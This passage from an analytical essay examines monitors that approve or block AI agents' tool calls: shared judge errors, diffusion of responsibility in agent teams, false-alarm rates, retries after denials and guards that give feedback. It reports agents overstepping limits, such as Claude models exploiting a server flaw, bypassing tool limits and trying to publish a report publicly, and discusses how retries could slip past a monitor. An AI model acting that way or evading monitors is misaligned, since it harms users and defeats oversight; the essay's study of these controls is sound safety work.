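Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that doesn't need labelled examples. A developer gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate requests. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

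All of these measurements come from questions with fixed answers, so the correlation between monitors of agent actions could be higher or lower. Measuring it would take a lot of data. In a collection of 52 overeager actions, like the one Anthropic used for auto mode, two monitors that each missed 10% would both miss about 0.5 actions on average if their errors were independent and about 2.2 if the correlation were 0.36. Random variation could easily hide that difference.

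### When agents check each other's work

A second judge can also fail to check things it could check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided a program into eight parts and gave one to each of the other agents.

One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

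The teams gave up much more safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer couldn't have predicted how a team would behave on one task from its results on the other.

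Reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. A programmer couldn't mark its part as finished until the reviewer approved it, so the reviewer had something close to a veto. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't make the results reliable. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

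To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The explanation fits less well in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

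In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one agent became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The study covered only Claude models, and the teams were building software, so it provides little evidence about how often a dedicated monitor would miss a dangerous tool call. But it shows that adding a reviewer and telling it to think about safety doesn't ensure that anyone checks the result. A monitor that approves tool calls one at a time could have a similar gap. For example, it might approve each step of a data migration while no component is assigned to check that the data still exists at the end.

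### Which kind of separation helps

Judging the action in a separate context is enough to prevent a model from being lenient towards its own action, even if the judge is a copy with identical weights. The new context can include the full transcript, so the developer doesn't have to withhold any evidence. Protecting the monitor against prompt injections is a separate reason to shorten the transcript.

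A monitor with separate weights can still share many of the acting model's mistakes. Models from different companies share no weights, yet they make many of the same mistakes, probably because they learned from similar data by similar methods. A reviewer fine-tuned from the acting model also has different weights, but it would presumably keep most of the original's misconceptions. To catch those, a developer needs a monitor that is accurate enough to be worth adding and whose training or input leads it to make different errors. Anthropic's probe and text classifier complemented each other even though their training examples came from the same collection, which suggests that a different input can sometimes be enough to make the errors differ.

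Catching many overeager actions requires new evidence instead, because a copy or a rival company's model with the same transcript would probably approve them too. In the dinner case, any model could find that evidence by looking up the unread message, but in the branch case the user may have to provide it.

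## What blocking costs and what happens after a block

Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so most of a monitor's blocks can be mistakes even when its error rates are low. How much these mistakes matter depends largely on what the agent does after being blocked.

### How often a block is right

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if ten of every 10,000 actions are harmful, only about one block in six stops a harmful action.

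In general, if a share *π* of actions is harmful, *m* is the false-negative rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

*π*(1 − *m*) / (*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The same monitor gives very different results as *π* changes:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
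| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 41.5 | 40 | 51% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The figure of ten is an assumption, and the true share surely varies between agents and kinds of work. When harm is this rare, catching more of it barely improves the share of blocks that are correct. Even if a monitor caught every harmful action, only 20% of its blocks would be correct. Raising that share to half would require cutting the false-positive rate to about 0.08%, a fifth of the published rate.

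A count of blocks is poor evidence that a monitor prevents harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if each harmless action reviewed has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. One Gusto engineer said that the blocks he had met made sense, which is more relevant than the count, but this is one person's experience in an article from the vendor.

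### When a block is worth its cost

A monitor that is wrong five times out of six can still be well worth having. The rule for refusing a chatbot's answer applies to actions too. If *p* is the probability of harm, *C* the cost of blocking a harmless action and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one through, blocking is cheaper on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

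Suppose a wrong block delays the agent by two minutes while it finds another way, and a team needs ten hours to rebuild a shared branch deleted by mistake. The monitor should block the deletion if the probability that the user didn't want it is above 2/(2 + 600), or about 0.3%, so it should block even if it estimates a 99% chance that the user wanted it. For a temporary file that takes five minutes to recreate, the threshold is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. Using one threshold for both would let through too many branch deletions or block too many temporary file deletions.

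At the same rates, the 40 wrong blocks across all 10,000 actions waste 80 minutes, and the eight or so correct ones save about 83 hours. The time saved would equal the time wasted if the average harm took up only ten minutes.

This method can also be used to estimate roughly whether auto mode needs its slower second check. Without that check, the monitor would wrongly block about 810 more harmless actions and catch about one more harmful one. If each wrong block wastes two minutes, dropping the check is worthwhile only if the average harm is worse than losing about 26 hours of work. The second check therefore makes sense for ordinary programming, but a company whose agent works on a live customer database might reasonably do without it.

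Developers rarely know *p*, because a monitor's score isn't necessarily a probability and some monitors return only yes or no. *C* is also hard to measure, because it includes what people do when they lose patience. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users react the same way, by switching to a mode with no sandbox. Once a user does that, the *C* of the earlier interruptions also includes the harm from every harmful action that nobody is checking for any more.

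### How well people do the same job

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97% by August. Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't establish this, because if one in 1,000 actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejected only harmful actions would approve 99.9% of them all. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions, which is better evidence of reflexive approval, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

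Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. The testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later, while auto mode's stayed flat. They rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937.

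Anthropic concludes from this and other tests that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The claim is convincing for obviously dangerous commands, even allowing for the fact that the testers had no project of their own to lose. It is much less certain for commands whose danger depends on what the user meant, because auto mode does worse on those and Anthropic hasn't tested people on the same cases. Its 52 real overeager actions can't be used for the comparison, since some were collected because an employee had denied them. Those denials do show that an attentive person sometimes catches such actions.

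Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, which also favoured auto mode, is weaker still because it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flag a larger number of harmless sessions in auto mode, its measured rate of harm falls even though nobody is safer. The comparison also doesn't account for how much more work people give an agent that rarely interrupts them. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once. If auto mode halved the harm per session but a user ran three times as many sessions, total harm would rise by half.

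An average user who clicks through prompts is also a low standard for comparison. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Some of its customers follow that advice. The Gusto engineer goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, where there are fewer commands to read and mistakes do more damage.

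### What the agent does after a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a denial in place of the tool's result. The denial includes the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". It keeps *C* small because a false alarm usually results in one retry. If every block ended the session, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would give a harmless session with 100 reviewed actions a 33% chance of ending early.

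Auto mode stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no one to ask, it ends the process. Three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely rare, so three straight denials usually mean either that the agent keeps trying to do something harmful or that the reviewer has misunderstood the task, and a person can tell which.

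Codex also tells the agent why an action was denied. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of denials. OpenAI stops the run after repeated denials and watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

An incident inside Anthropic shows why limits are needed. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports that auto mode denied the fallback and asked the user what to do. The fallback was far more dangerous than the original upload, so a monitor has to judge each new attempt as carefully as the one before.

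### Three tries at a 17% miss rate

Each retry also gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If an agent makes three attempts at the same harmful result, and the monitor misses each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ = 0.43.

For 20 attempts, the chance is 98%. If the attempts were independent, a limit of 20 would do little to stop a persistent agent.

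Real attempts aren't independent, because most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from the same mistake, misreading what the user had consented to. A reviewer that interprets "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch will probably approve the first attempt, and one that doesn't will probably reject all three. If the reviewer's interpretation never changed, the chance of approval would be 17% whether the agent made one attempt or three.

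The truth could easily be in between. Suppose the reviewer misreads consent in 15% of cases and misses 90% of attempts in those cases, but only about 4% in the rest. Its average miss rate is still 17%, and the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is about 25%. Some randomness remains, since Claude Code's reviewer can give different verdicts on the same action in different runs.

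Retries can also change the chance that a harmful action gets through, because the agent has read the reason for the denial. It may propose something safer, which is the purpose of giving the reason. It may also propose something equally harmful that avoids the reviewer's stated objection, which could raise the miss rate on later attempts above 17%. Anthropic's published rates are for single actions, so they don't show which effect is larger.

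### Feedback that helps the agent revise its plan

Two research systems from 2026 test whether a monitor's explanation helps an agent finish its task safely. In *ToolSafe* (January 2026), Mou, Xue and colleagues trained a guard model that reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and how safe the call is. The agent receives the analysis and judgments before the call runs and can choose a different action.

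They compared this with a system that uses the same guard but ends the run when it detects a problem. The tests were AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. With an agent based on GPT-4o, the results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Measure | No guard | Guard ends the run | Guard gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 56.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
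| AgentDojo | User's tasks completed | 26.9 | 20.8 | 42.8 |
| ASB, attack in the user's request | Attacks that succeeded | 82.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| ASB, attack in the user's request | User's tasks completed | 12.5 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
| ASB, attack in tool results | Attacks that succeeded | 80.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| ASB, attack in tool results | User's tasks completed | 48.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

Feedback was nearly as safe as ending the run, and the agent completed more tasks with it than with no guard. Across their experiments, Mou and colleagues report that harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average and completed tasks under attack rose by about 10%. The system that ended the run also had a separate input filter, so feedback may not explain the whole difference between the last two columns.

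The content of the feedback mattered. On the last of these tests, attacks on a smaller agent succeeded 26% of the time when it received only a safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis. The guard's accuracy also mattered. When Mou and colleagues gave the GPT-4o agent feedback from either of two other guard models, it completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than it did with no guard.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a monitor needs a third verdict besides allowing and blocking, because many plans are only partly unsafe. For example, an agent summarising a user's email might read a malicious message and plan to finish the summary and also forward a password. The paper's guard can tell the agent to proceed, refuse or update its plan. After an "update" verdict, the agent drops the harmful part and the guard checks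 the new plan, up to three times.

Across four agents and two kinds of prompt injection, the average attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 10.4%, and the average share of users' tasks completed rose from 28.5% to 68.6%. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to a final decision after one more revision, and 2.5% reached the limit.

The third verdict wasn't enough by itself. The guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. When the researchers used the original model in the same role, it tended to reject whole tasks. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, but the agents completed only 26% of tasks. Training on examples of partly unsafe plans made the guard much more useful, but it also let about twice as many attacks through.

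Sun and colleagues also tested ToolSafe and got much worse results than its developers had reported. When the attack was in a tool result, adding ToolSafe cut the share of tasks completed from 58% to 10% with Kimi-2.5 and from 36% to 10% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2% to 16%. Sun and colleagues modified the benchmark and were testing a rival method, so their results aren't conclusive about how good ToolSafe is, but its gains in completed tasks evidently don't carry over to every agent.

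Feedback also helps less when the agent already does well without it. In tests of GPT-5.1 with attacks in tool results, Sun and colleagues' system reduced the attack success rate from 27% to 11% but raised the task completion rate only from 70% to 73%.

Both studies concern attacks and directly harmful requests, which a guard can often recognise. OSGuard's monitor also explained its vetoes and let the agent try again, but this can help only when the monitor detects the problem. On innocent tasks with hidden hazards, the number of safe completions didn't rise.

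### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes agents that met an obstacle and, in most cases, worked around it instead of stopping. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

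The report doesn't show how common this behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. Also, most of the obstacles were technical, such as a fee or a tool's limits. An agent might respond differently to a reviewer that denies an action and explains why.

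Even so, the cases are a reason for caution about the feedback studies. In a prompt injection test, the harmful action has nothing to do with the user's task, so an agent that accepts the guard's advice can return to that task. In the October cases, the restriction hindered the agent's task, and accepting it could have meant failing. Overeager actions usually resemble the October cases. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

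Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. Rijo writes that the new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is little evidence that the tools would block workarounds it hasn't seen.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic was already using in its riskiest tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task removes the danger of retries but makes false alarms much more disruptive. To keep the chance of wrongly ending a harmless 100-action task below 1%, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per action, one-fortieth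 of auto mode's rate.

A developer can also make workarounds less likely before the agent starts. Anthropic advises outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it and may go beyond what the test allows. A task can also become unsolvable when the monitor blocks the only route to the user's goal, so the agent needs an acceptable way to report that it couldn't finish.

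Alerting a person helps only if that person takes the alert seriously. When five alerts in six are wrong, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right most of the time. During training, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.
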